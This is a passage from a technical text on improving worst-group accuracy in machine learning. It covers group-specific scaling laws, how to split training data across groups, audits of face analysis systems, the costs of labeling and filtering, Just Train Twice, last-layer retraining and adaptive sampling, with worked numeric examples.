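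Models trained on this selection, which used 10% of the data and no group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds, 83.4% on the coloured digits, 79.4% on MetaShift and 84.3% on UrbanCars-B. On MetaShift, where the group-balanced subset had done worse than the full dataset, this selection did 6 points better. But average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%, and the method needs the full dataset to train the two networks that choose the 10%.

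## When collecting examples of the worst group helps

Collecting examples from the worst group adds new data, while reweighting and discarding only change the balance of the examples a developer already has. In many experiments, adding examples from the worst group lowers its error more than adding the same number of other examples. In other experiments, the group's share of the training data hardly matters, and a few models did better on a group when trained on none of its examples.

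### A scaling law that counts the group separately

A learning curve for a single group assumes that the groups' proportions stay fixed. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, replaced it with a formula that counts the group's own examples and the total separately:

loss(g) ≈ a(g) × n(g)^(−p(g)) + b(g) × n^(−q(g)) + δ(g)

Here n(g) is the number of training examples from group g, and n is the total across all groups. The other symbols, including the floor δ(g), are non-negative numbers fitted separately for each group. Only the group's own examples reduce the first term, while any example reduces the second.

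House prices illustrate why both counts matter. Suppose prices rise with floor area at the same rate in two cities, but one city is more expensive overall. Sales in either city help estimate the price of an extra square metre, but only a city's own sales help estimate its general price level. Rolf and colleagues show that, for a linear model of this kind with d input variables, the expected squared error is σ² × (1 + 1/n(g)), plus a term of order σ² × d/n, where σ² is the noise variance.

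They fitted the formula to five tasks by training on subsets of different sizes and mixes:

- *CIFAR-4* contains small photographs, and the model predicts whether the subject moves by air or by land. The groups are animals and vehicles.
- *ISIC* contains pictures of skin lesions, which the model classifies as benign or malignant. The groups are patients under 55 and patients of 55 or over.
- *Mooc* contains records of online students, and the model predicts who earns a certificate. The groups differ in education.
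- *Goodreads* contains book reviews, and the model predicts the star rating. The groups are history and fantasy.
- *Adult* is the census income task that Chen and colleagues used. The groups are women and men.

The next table uses the fitted values to compare two ways of enlarging each dataset. Each comparison starts with equal numbers from both groups, and the table shows the group with the higher predicted loss. For ISIC and Mooc, the loss is the share of positive-negative pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

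| Task | Worse group and its examples | Loss now | After doubling the group | After adding as many from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Animals, 5,000 | 3.6% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| ISIC | Under 55, 2,046 | 14.7% | 13.3% | 14.1% |
| Mooc | Secondary education or less, 1,949 | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Goodreads | Fantasy, 25,000 | 0.552 stars | 0.538 stars | 0.545 stars |
| Adult | Men, 5,386 | 17.5% | 17.3% | 17.5% |

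According to the fitted curve, adding pictures of vehicles doesn't help with animals, so only collecting more pictures of animals does. For the younger skin patients, a new example from the group helps about as much as 2.4 examples from the older patients. For fantasy reviews, the ratio is about 2. Neither kind of data helps much with men's incomes, because the fitted floor is 16%.

These figures use the published values directly as a(g) and b(g), which the paper's formula writes as σ² and τ². The paper's table labels the values σ and τ, but squaring them would imply an error of about 0.6% for women in the census data, which is implausibly low given how many high-earning women Chen and colleagues' model missed on this task.

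The fits are also uncertain. The fitted a for fantasy reviews is 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69, and the fitted floor is zero with a standard deviation of 0.72. The curve describes the measured losses well, but it can't show how much collecting more fantasy reviews would reduce the remaining loss.

### How many examples each group should get

Suppose the developer can afford a fixed total of n examples and wants the lowest average loss. If all groups have the same exponent p, the second term and the floor don't depend on the mix. At the best mix, swapping one example between two groups leaves the average loss unchanged. This gives each group the share

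share(g) = (γ(g) × a(g))^(1/(p + 1)) / (the sum of the same expression over all groups)

where γ(g) is the group's share of the population on which the developer will use the model. If a is the same for two groups and p is 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up about 19% of the training set. Small groups should therefore get more than their population share even when only the average matters. The first few hundred examples of a group reduce its loss much more than the next few hundred, which more than compensates for its small weight in the average.

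To minimize the worst group's loss, the developer instead predicts every group's loss at each possible mix and chooses the mix where the highest predicted loss is smallest. With two groups, the predicted losses are usually equal at that mix.

CIFAR-4 shows how far apart the two goals can be. Rolf and colleagues set animals at 10% of the population. The fitted values for animals are a = 1.9, p = 0.47 and δ = 0.0011, and those for vehicles are a = 1.6, p = 0.54 and δ = 0.0014. The second term is negligible for both. With 1,000 animals in a training set of 10,000, the predicted error on animals is

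1.9 × 1,000^(−0.47) + 0.0011 = 0.075

or 7.5%. The same calculation for other mixes gives:

| Animals in the training set | Error on animals | Error on vehicles | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in the population) | 7.5% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 26% (lowest average error) | 4.8% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 81% (lowest worst-group error) | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Raising the share of animals from 10% to 50% halves the error on animals without raising the average error. Raising it further to 81% lowers the error on animals by only another 0.7 points and raises the average error by almost one point. The formula with a common exponent of 0.5 would put the lowest average error at 21% animals instead of 26%, because it leaves out the difference between the two exponents.

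Actual training runs showed the same general pattern. Average error on CIFAR-4 changed little over a wide range of mixes and rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the data. Each group's error varied much more. A developer can therefore often increase the worst group's share of the data without losing much average accuracy.

However, choosing the mix only to minimize the highest group error can waste data. In the census task, the predicted error is higher for men than for women at any reasonable mix, so this rule would give nearly the whole sample to men. According to the fitted curves, that would lower men's error by less than 0.2 points.

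Rolf and colleagues also compared better allocation with reweighting and, on the image tasks, with group DRO. Both methods helped most when a group had a very small share of the data, but less than a well-chosen training set did. Weighting 100 examples tenfold gives them the influence of 1,000, but it also multiplies the influence of anything unusual about them. Reweighting had little effect on the course and census tasks, and it increased the loss on book reviews.

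### Using a pilot sample to choose the mix

A developer doesn't know the fitted values before collecting data, so Rolf and colleagues simulated estimating them from a pilot sample of Goodreads reviews. They drew 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the curves to this sample, and used the curves to choose the mix of genres for a new training set of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. They repeated this with ten different pilot samples.

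On average, the mix chosen this way gave a lower worst-group loss than either equal shares or the population shares, without raising the average loss. But the recommendation depended heavily on which reviews were in the pilot. For a new set of 5,000 reviews, the same size as the pilot, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4%, so the pilot was still informative. For 40,000 reviews, the share ranged from 0.002% to 82%, which made the pilot almost useless for planning a set that large.

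The formula also assumes that examples from other groups never do harm. ISIC combines images from several studies, and the largest, SONIC, contributed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of benign lesions. When the researchers left SONIC out of training, the share of correctly ranked pairs in the other studies rose from 89.0% to 90.5%, an improvement the formula cannot describe with any non-negative value of b(g).

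### Commercial face analysis before and after an audit

In 2017, an audit called Gender Shades tested three companies' systems for classifying the gender of a face. Its benchmark consisted of photographs of members of parliament, with similar numbers of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. All the systems did worst on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after each company had released a new version. The gap in the table is the difference in error between the best and worst of four groups defined by gender and skin type.

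| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Error on darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 points, while error on lighter-skinned men, already close to zero, fell by at most 0.3, so the gaps closed because the worst group improved. Some researchers had suggested that poor lighting of dark skin limits what any system can do, but the new results from Microsoft and Megvii make that unlikely to be the main explanation for the high error.

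It is less certain that new training data caused the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both emphasized training data in their announcements, and Rolf and colleagues say the companies collected data selectively for the groups their systems did badly on. But the companies did not publish what data they had added, and they may have changed their models and training methods at the same time. Raji and Buolamwini do not settle on a cause. They also warn that a company could have tuned its system to this benchmark, since the original study gave enough information to reconstruct the benchmark.

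Amazon's and Kairos's systems, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women in 2018. This suggests that the improvement was not simply an industry-wide trend, although nobody had measured those two systems in 2017.

The error rate here also depended on how it was measured. IBM reported an error rate of only 3.5% on darker-skinned women in its own replication, compared with 17.0% in the second audit, because it counted only predictions in which the system was at least 99% confident.

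### When the group's share hardly matters

In several medical imaging cases, training on more examples of a group did not remove its disadvantage. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from two large collections, NIH and CheXpert. It kept the size of the training set fixed and made women 0%, 50% or 100% of it.

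If under-representation were the only problem, a model trained on only one sex would do better on that sex. This happened for only some diseases. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the NIH models did better on men even when trained only on women. On CheXpert, the pattern was reversed.

Breast tissue can obscure the lungs in an X-ray, so the researchers cropped the lower two fifths of every image. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. They then tested the pneumothorax models on images from collections other than the ones used to train them. Large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection the model was trained on. The cause therefore seems to lie in the NIH test images or their labels, so adding women to the training set would not remove the gap.

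The researchers found signs of wrong labels, especially among X-rays marked as showing no disease. Chest drains are another possible cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models in both collections did worse on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, and on those with a drain but no collapsed lung.

*Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (Čevora, Glocker and Bai, 2024) found both outcomes. The study trained models to outline organs in CT scans and scored them by how well the predicted outline overlapped the correct one. It compared all-male with all-female training sets of the same size from two collections, TotalSegmentator and AMOS.

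For men's left kidneys in TotalSegmentator, training on women lowered the overlap score by about 6%, so male examples were valuable. But for women's left kidneys in AMOS, training on men raised the score by 1.25% compared with training on women. The proposed explanation is that variety in the training set matters more than matching the patients' sex. In TotalSegmentator, men's kidneys varied more in volume than women's (standard deviation of 80 mL versus 69 mL).

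The explanation is tentative. The study tested 80 differences at the 5% level, so about four would look significant by chance even if no training set were better than another. It also compared only single-sex training sets, and a mixture of men and women might have done better than either.

Schrouff and colleagues (2024) derived conditions under which balancing the data does not make a model fairer. They used causal diagrams, which map how a group, a label and the input influence one another. Applying these conditions is difficult because a developer has to know the causal structure of the data.

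### Changing one group's share at a time

In a second paper on groups, *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues tested many attributes in the same way. They trained a model on part of a dataset, then continued training it on 11 further sets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They did this for coloured digits, chest X-rays (MIMIC), skin lesions (HAM10000) and online comments (CivilComments), with nine runs for each mix.

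The researchers fitted a straight line to the balanced accuracy on each group against that group's share of the training data, then averaged the slopes of the two groups for each attribute. A slope of 0.10 means that accuracy on a group rises by about 10 points as its share goes from 0% to 100%. The table shows some of the slopes for retraining the whole network and for retraining only its last layer.

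| Dataset | Attribute | Slope, whole network | Slope, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Source of the picture | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| HAM10000 | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| CivilComments | Mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| CivilComments | Mentions race | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| MIMIC | Direction of the X-ray | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| MIMIC | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| MIMIC | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
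| MIMIC | Race | −0.003 | −0.002 |

Dividing the HAM10000 pictures at random, which leaves no systematic difference between the groups, gave a slope of −0.010 for the whole network, so slopes of that size mean little in this small dataset. Dividing them by source gave a slope 13 times as large. In MIMIC, by contrast, the model did about equally well on women whether it continued training only on women or only on men.

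The relationship was not always linear. On average, the loss changed about twice as fast in the first and last tenths of the range, so the first examples of an absent group help more than you would expect from the overall slope.

The researchers found that three common explanations did not consistently predict which groups would gain: a small share of the original training data, low initial accuracy, and imbalanced classes. Some groups with less than 20% of the original data gained nothing from a larger share.

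However, groups with lower initial accuracy did gain more in CivilComments (a correlation of 0.93) and MIMIC (0.52), though not in HAM10000 (0.06). Class balance also correlated strongly with the gains in CivilComments. These correlations are weak evidence either way, because each dataset had only 10 to 22 groups and many of the groups shared examples. Targeting the worst-performing group is a reasonable guess, but it needs testing.

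### How far apart the groups lie inside the model

Alloula and colleagues propose a different predictor. A trained network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, which the last layer uses to choose an answer. If men and women with the same diagnosis have similar representations, whatever the last layer learns from men also applies to women. If the representations differ, the last layer needs examples of both.

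A developer can measure this in three steps:

1. Run held-out examples from both groups through the trained network and save their representations.
2. Separate the examples by class label, so that a difference in how common a disease is doesn't count as a difference between the groups.
3. Within each class, compare how the two groups' representations are distributed, and average the result.

The main measure is the *total variation distance*. It divides the range of values into bins and compares the share p(b) of one group in each bin b with the share q(b) of the other:

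distance = ½ × Σ |p(b) − q(b)|

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other fall in the first of two bins, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

In the coloured-digits experiment, the model had to tell odd digits from even ones. Red and green digits lay about as close together in its representation as two random groups. Digits below five and digits of five or more were about twice as far apart, with a distance of 0.17. As predicted, accuracy on a colour barely depended on its share of the training data, while accuracy on a range of digits dropped sharply as its share approached zero. All these groups were equally common and equally easy at the start, so none of the three usual explanations accounts for the difference.

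The researchers support the predictor with a theorem. Take two models that use the same fixed representation but have last layers trained on different mixes. Suppose that within each class, the total variation distance between the groups in the test data is at most ε. Then, for either group g,

|accuracy₁(g) − accuracy₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |accuracy₁ − accuracy₂|

where the accuracies on the right are for all groups together. The reasoning is that a last layer assigns an answer to each region of the representation. If both groups are spread over the regions in nearly the same way, the accuracy of any last layer on one group can differ from its overall accuracy by at most ε. With two models, the difference can occur twice. An earlier version of the theorem had 4ε.

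The bound is loose. With ε = 0.05 and no change in overall accuracy, it still allows a group's accuracy to change by 10 points, five times the largest slope measured for the last layer. A small distance limits what a new mix can achieve, but a large distance doesn't guarantee any gain, for example when the group's remaining errors come from noise.

Another gap between the theorem and the measurement is that the theorem concerns the distance between complete representations, whereas the researchers measured the distance for each number in the representation separately and averaged the results. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers that are each +1 or −1 equally often. If the two numbers always match in one group and always differ in the other, the distance for each number is 0, but the complete representations never overlap. The measured distance can therefore be much smaller than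 the ε that the theorem needs.

The evidence for the predictor is mainly empirical. Across the real datasets, groups that were further apart were more sensitive to their share of the data. This also held for networks retrained in full or trained from scratch, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93.

They also added a penalty in MIMIC to make the groups' representations more similar. The average change in accuracy across mixes fell from 1 point to zero, as the theory predicts. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty is useful for testing the explanation but not as a remedy.

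### A test on two radiology models

A more realistic test used CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two models that other researchers had trained on more than a million medical images each. Alloula and colleagues first measured the distances between groups and predicted which attributes would matter. Imaging attributes, such as the direction of the X-ray and the type of scanner, separated the groups most. Age came next, then ethnicity and gender.

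They then trained a new last layer on 16,000 MIMIC images in different mixes. Balancing by direction or scanner raised the average accuracy of the groups by about 3 points according to the main text, or 2 according to a figure caption. Balancing by gender or race made little difference. The researchers conclude that developers should prioritize balancing imaging attributes and otherwise spend the budget on the overall quality and amount of data.

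That advice needs two qualifications. All these experiments changed the groups' shares of a fixed-size dataset, so the total n in Rolf and colleagues' formula stayed the same. A slope of zero therefore suggests that the first term is small, but the second could still be large. In that case, collecting 5,000 more X-rays of women might lower the error on women, but 5,000 more X-rays of men would work equally well. When the slope is flat, it makes sense to collect whichever examples are cheapest, unless other evidence shows that the group's error has reached its floor.

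The other qualification is that the groups were defined by an attribute alone, such as being male, and each group kept the same balance of classes as its share of the data changed. Collecting blond men for CelebA is different because it changes the balance of hair colours among men, which weakens the gender shortcut. It could therefore help a lot even if the slope for men as a whole were flat.

The researchers also tried to fit Rolf and colleagues' formula to MIMIC, but the fits were unstable. For one sex, the estimated coefficient on the total number of examples was about 3,100, with a standard deviation of about 13,700. The researchers suggest that the formula works poorly when a model's performance on a group doesn't change with that group's share of the data. Their straight-line fits are more stable, but can't be used to predict what happens when the dataset grows.

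### Checks before paying for collection

Once a developer has confirmed that the gap is real and not mainly due to noise or an unsuitable model, they can run most of the useful checks on existing data.

1. *Rebalance first.* Reweighting or subsampling costs almost nothing. If it fixes the group, new examples may be unnecessary. If it doesn't, the rebalanced model is the right baseline for judging new data.
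2. *Withhold some of the worst group.* Train on a quarter, half and all of the group's examples, and keep every other example each time. If error on the group is still falling between half and all, further examples will probably help.
3. *Swap examples.* Replace half of the group's examples with the same number from other groups that have the same class labels. If accuracy on the group doesn't fall, its own examples are no more useful than others, and there is no reason to pay extra for them.
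4. *Measure the distance between representations.* Compare it with the distance between two random groups of the same sizes, because small samples exaggerate it. In HAM10000, where the smallest group had only 60 examples, even random groups had a distance above 0.25.
5. *Inspect a few dozen errors.* If they share an object such as a chest drain, or if many labels are wrong, the developer should target those cases instead of the group as a whole.

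If these checks suggest that collection will help, the developer can test the real collection process with a small pilot, since it may produce different examples from those already in the dataset. The developer trains three models, several times each: one on the current data, one with the new worst-group examples added, and one with the same number of new examples from other groups added instead. Comparing the last two shows whether any gain comes from adding worst-group examples in particular or just from having more data.

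The pilot has to be large enough to produce a measurable effect. Suppose the group's error is 20%, with no floor, and falls with an exponent of −0.2, as in the fit for the older skin patients. Adding 20% more examples would lower the error only to 19.3%. Doubling the group would lower it to 17.4%, and about 1,800 test cases from the group would make that difference larger than two standard errors. With an exponent of −0.47, as for the animals in CIFAR-4, doubling would lower the error to 14.4%, which would require only about 360 test cases. Scoring all the models on the same test cases usually reduces the number needed.

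For a group with 200 training examples, a pilot that doubles the group is affordable in many settings, though finding enough test cases may cost more than the pilot. For a group with 20,000, the withholding test is a better guide than any small pilot. In either case, the recommendations from the Goodreads pilots varied too much to justify fixing the mix for a much larger collection in advance. A developer can instead double the group in stages, refitting the curve before paying for each new batch.

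## What labels cost and where to spend them

Adding a training example from the worst group can mean paying to find it, to label its class, and to record its group. These costs vary with the source of the data. A hospital usually has each patient's sex on record but may have to pay a radiologist for the diagnosis. A photo archive may offer millions of pictures almost for free, but with neither hair colour nor gender recorded.

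### The price of finding rare examples

If a group makes up a share p of the source, finding k members by drawing at random takes on average

draws = k / p

Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA, so finding 1,000 more in a similar source would mean looking through about 117,000 pictures. Chance would rarely change this number by more than 6%.

Suppose a picture costs 1 cent and each label costs 5 cents (all prices in this example are invented). Checking the rarer attribute first is cheapest. Only 15% of the pictures show blond people, so a developer who checks hair colour first needs gender labels for about 17,500 pictures and pays $7,916 in total, or about $8 per blond man. Checking gender first would cost about $9,500, because 42% of the pictures show men and would then need a hair-colour label.

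If the pictures already have class labels, only the blond people still need gender labels. Finding each blond man then takes about 17 or 18 labels instead of 117.

### Filtering before anyone labels

A filter is a cheap program that selects pictures likely to show a blond man, so that people label only those. Suppose it costs a tenth of a cent per picture and selects 70% of the pictures that show a blond man, and that one in ten of the pictures it selects shows one. The table gives the cost of finding 1,000 pictures of blond men.

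| | Random search | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures obtained | 117,400 | 167,700 |
| Pictures that people label | 117,400 | 10,000 |
| Cost of obtaining and filtering | $1,174 | $1,844 |
| Cost of labels | $6,742 | $1,000 |
| Total | $7,916 | $2,844 |

The filter cuts the labeling cost by almost two thirds, but it misses 30% of the blond men, so the developer has to obtain more pictures. If a picture cost more than about 11 cents, the extra pictures would cost more than the filter saved. At $1 per picture, the random search would cost about $124,000 and the filtered one about $169,000. Filters are therefore most useful when raw data is cheap relative to labels.

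A filter can also bias the sample. Suppose half of the blond men are easy to recognize and half are hard, and the filter catches 90% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half. Then 64% of the blond men it finds are easy cases. A model that gets 80% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones right has a true accuracy of 50%, but scores 59% on the filtered sample. The developer should therefore not use that sample as a test set. As training data, it contains too few of the pictures the model gets wrong.

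The bias is worst when the filter is the failing model, because the pictures it identifies as blond men are the ones it already gets right. Labeling a random sample of the rejected pictures would reveal the bias, but only 0.27% of them show blond men, so finding 20 would require labeling about 7,400 pictures.

### Letting a first model find the exceptions

When the training set already has class labels, a model's own mistakes can partly replace group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the following procedure:

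1. Train a model with ERM, but stop early, before it can memorize the exceptions to the shortcut.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong. These are the error set.
3. Repeat each example in the error set several times in the training data, and train a second model on the result.

The method assumes that the first model learns the shortcut before the core feature, so that its errors come mainly from groups where the shortcut fails. On CelebA, the error set contained 94.7% of the blond men, who made up 9.4% of the set, about ten times their share of the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% with ERM to 81.1% with the method. Across four benchmarks, it closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example.

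On CelebA, much of this effect seems to come from balancing the classes. According to the published figures, about three quarters of the error set were blond women, whom the shortcut should help. Repeating each error 20 times would raise blond men from 0.85% to about 6% of the training data, and blond women from 14% to about 53%. Errors from groups the shortcut should help also mattered on Waterbirds, where removing waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each error with a random example from the same group lowered it only to 86%, so the mix of groups mattered more than the particular examples.

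Just Train Twice still needs group labels for validation, but a small number was enough. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.6% when Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, and 82.2% when they used 993 validation examples with group labels. On Waterbirds, 119 such examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, as good as the full 1,199, while half as many gave 76.0%.

The gain also depends on how well the developer tunes ERM. Idrissi and colleagues tuned it more thoroughly and found that Just Train Twice beat it by only 0.6 points on average.

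### Retraining only the last layer

Group labels can do more than guide the choice of settings. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, suspected that ERM learns the core features but gives them too little weight in the last layer. To test this, they trained a network on a version of Waterbirds that showed every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. It scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures, but 94% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but the backgrounds misled it.

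Their remedy leaves the features alone:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Take a held-out set with group labels and balance it by group subsampling.
3. Run these examples through the network and save their features.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the saved features, using logistic regression with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
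5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The two studies trained separate ERM models, so each method should be compared with the ERM row from its own study.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (Liu and colleagues) | Validation | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
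| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| ERM (Kirichenko and colleagues) | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Last-layer retraining nearly matched or beat group DRO on three of the four benchmarks, using group labels only for the validation set. If blond men are as rare in CelebA's validation set as in its training set, the validation set has about 170 of them, and each balanced subset has about 680 pictures. The class labels already show who is blond, so a developer could find those men by labeling the gender of about 3,000 blond people. Retraining also lowered average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

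The balanced examples should be ones the network hasn't trained on. Using a balanced subset of the training data instead gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% on CelebA. A network that has memorized its training examples produces features for them that may not be typical of new pictures.

Such a small set can correct the last layer but can't replace the original training. Training every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds validation data gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6%. Last-layer retraining therefore depends on the network having already learned the core features. When the network had not been pretrained on a large, general image collection, retraining the last layer reached 85.0% on CelebA but only 53.9% on Waterbirds.

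*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes two ways to reduce labeling further. The first is to retrain the last layer on data balanced only by class, which needs no group labels and proved a strong baseline. The second also reduces the number of class labels needed. The developer compares the trained network with a more constrained version of it, such as one saved early in training, then labels only held-out examples on which the two disagree and adjusts the last layer on them. This came close to the results with a group-balanced set while using less than 3% of the held-out class labels. Like Just Train Twice, it assumes that disagreement or error identifies the right examples.

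### Where inferring groups fails

That assumption is weaker when the shortcut takes time to learn. Joshi, Xue and colleagues tested this in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), using pictures of four kinds of scene, each of which usually contained a particular kind of object. Sports equipment, for example, appeared in 98.5% of the recreational scenes. The equipment was always a golf ball in the "fast" version, but it could be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball in the "slow" version, which takes a network longer to learn.

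Three of their methods inferred the groups. Besides Just Train Twice, they used SPARE, which clusters a model's outputs early in training, and EIIL, which searches for a split of the data on which the first model performs unevenly. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Fast shortcut | Slow shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
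| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | 64.7% | 65.5% |

The slow shortcut did less harm to ERM but was harder for Just Train Twice and SPARE to correct. While a model is still learning the shortcut, it also uses some core features, so it already gets some minority examples right. Both methods then treat those examples as part of the majority. The researchers say all group inference struggles here, but EIIL did slightly better on the slow version, roughly matching group DRO with true labels.

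The problem was also harder on datasets with more groups. Averaged over eight methods, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was about 5 points on the two datasets with four groups, 13 on the two with eight, and 15 on the one with sixteen. (These averages come from the published results. The paper's text gives 5, 10 and 18.) The datasets differ in other ways too, and part of the increase is probably due to chance, because the lowest measured score tends to fall further below the true accuracy as the number of groups grows. With about 250 test pictures per group, sixteen groups that all had a true accuracy of 70% would have a lowest score of around 65%.

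Group-inference methods also take more computation to tune, because each combination of settings requires inferring the groups and then training a second model. Joshi and colleagues estimate that tuning them takes about 100 times as much computation as tuning other methods. They suggest checking the inferred groups against a validation set with group labels and training the second model only for the settings that infer groups most accurately. The accuracy of the inferred groups correlated with final worst-group accuracy, though less closely for SPARE.

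### Choosing a model without any group labels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, asked how much a developer loses by having no group labels even for validation. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Without any group labels, Just Train Twice scored 48.3% on the worst group of CelebA, compared with 57.6% for ERM.

However, a simple rule for choosing models worked well. The researchers decided when to stop training by using worst-class accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on whichever class it does worst on. Measuring it requires only class labels. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy this rule lost compared with stopping at the best point for the worst group.

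| Stopping rule | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | CivilComments | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

The rule also worked for choosing training settings. Results were on average less than 2 points worse than with group labels, a much smaller drop than Idrissi and colleagues found when they chose settings by average accuracy.

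In CelebA, blond women make up 94% of the blond class, so accuracy on that class mostly measures accuracy on them. Liu and colleagues' ERM model correctly classified 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men, or about 87% of the class at the training proportions. Ten more points on blond men would raise class accuracy by only 0.6 points, so the rule can miss such an improvement. It can still help, mainly because it favours models that predict "blond" more often, which raises accuracy on blond people of both sexes.

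Worst-class accuracy doesn't help in this way when the classes are equally common and the shortcut is equally strong in each. In the earlier bird example, classifying by background is right for 95% of each class, and classifying by shape is right for 90%. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would therefore pick the background rule, even though it gets every conflicting picture wrong. A validation set with the backgrounds evenly split would fix this, but building one usually requires group labels.

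The later study by Joshi and colleagues doesn't show how far the rule extends, because they used group labels to choose every model. Their new datasets would be a demanding test of the rule, because the classes are equally common. They did confirm that the choice matters, since the worst settings within the recommended ranges reached at most 30% of the best settings' worst-group accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also tested which failures rebalancing can fix. Balancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and by 11.9 on those with rare classes. It made no difference where one attribute was rare, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test set contained groups absent from training. In those last two cases, the money is better spent on new examples or better features than on group labels for existing data. On several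 datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy also had lower precision on their worst class, meaning that more of their predictions of that class were false alarms, so a hospital would need to check both measures before deploying a model.

A developer who can afford some group labels may not need them for the whole training set. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated choosing between five training methods on census data while hiding some people's race and sex during training. When a random 10% of the training labels remained, the choice differed from the one made with full labels in 42% of cases. Rerunning with full labels and a different random seed changed the choice more often, in 54% of cases. With no training labels, the two methods that balance or mix groups became identical to ERM. The simulation kept all the labels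 for comparing the methods, so it supports collecting fewer labels for training but not for validation.

### Collecting from the group with the highest loss

Adaptive collection decides what to buy next while the model is being developed:

1. Train a model on the current data.
2. Measure its loss on each group in a held-out set.
3. Collect a batch of examples from the group with the highest loss.
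4. Add the batch to the training data and repeat.

*Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule to choose each training example. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) adds an allowance for uncertainty, so that a group with few examples isn't passed over because its measured loss is low by chance.

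Both approaches respond to high loss, but high loss doesn't mean that more data will help. In the earlier learning-curve example, group A had an error of 20% with a floor of 4%, and group B had an error of 21% with a floor of 19%. Suppose each group has 5,000 training examples, only examples from a group lower that group's error, and the developer can afford 20,000 more.

| How the developer spends the budget | Error of group A | Error of group B |
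|---|---|---|
| No new examples | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Always the group with the highest error | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| Everything on group A | 13.9% | 21.0% |

The adaptive rule allocates the whole budget of 20,000 examples to B, since B's error would not fall to A's level until the developer had bought about 45,000 examples. B's error is already close to its floor, so it falls by only 0.8 points, when the same money could have lowered A's error by 6.1 points. Spending on B is still the better choice if the only goal is to lower the highest error.

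A better rule is to compare how much the next batch would lower each group's error. The next 1,000 examples would lower A's error by 0.85 points and B's by 0.11, so A would be the better purchase unless its examples cost more than about eight times as much. The search costs matter here because a rare group can be both the most useful and the most expensive to collect.

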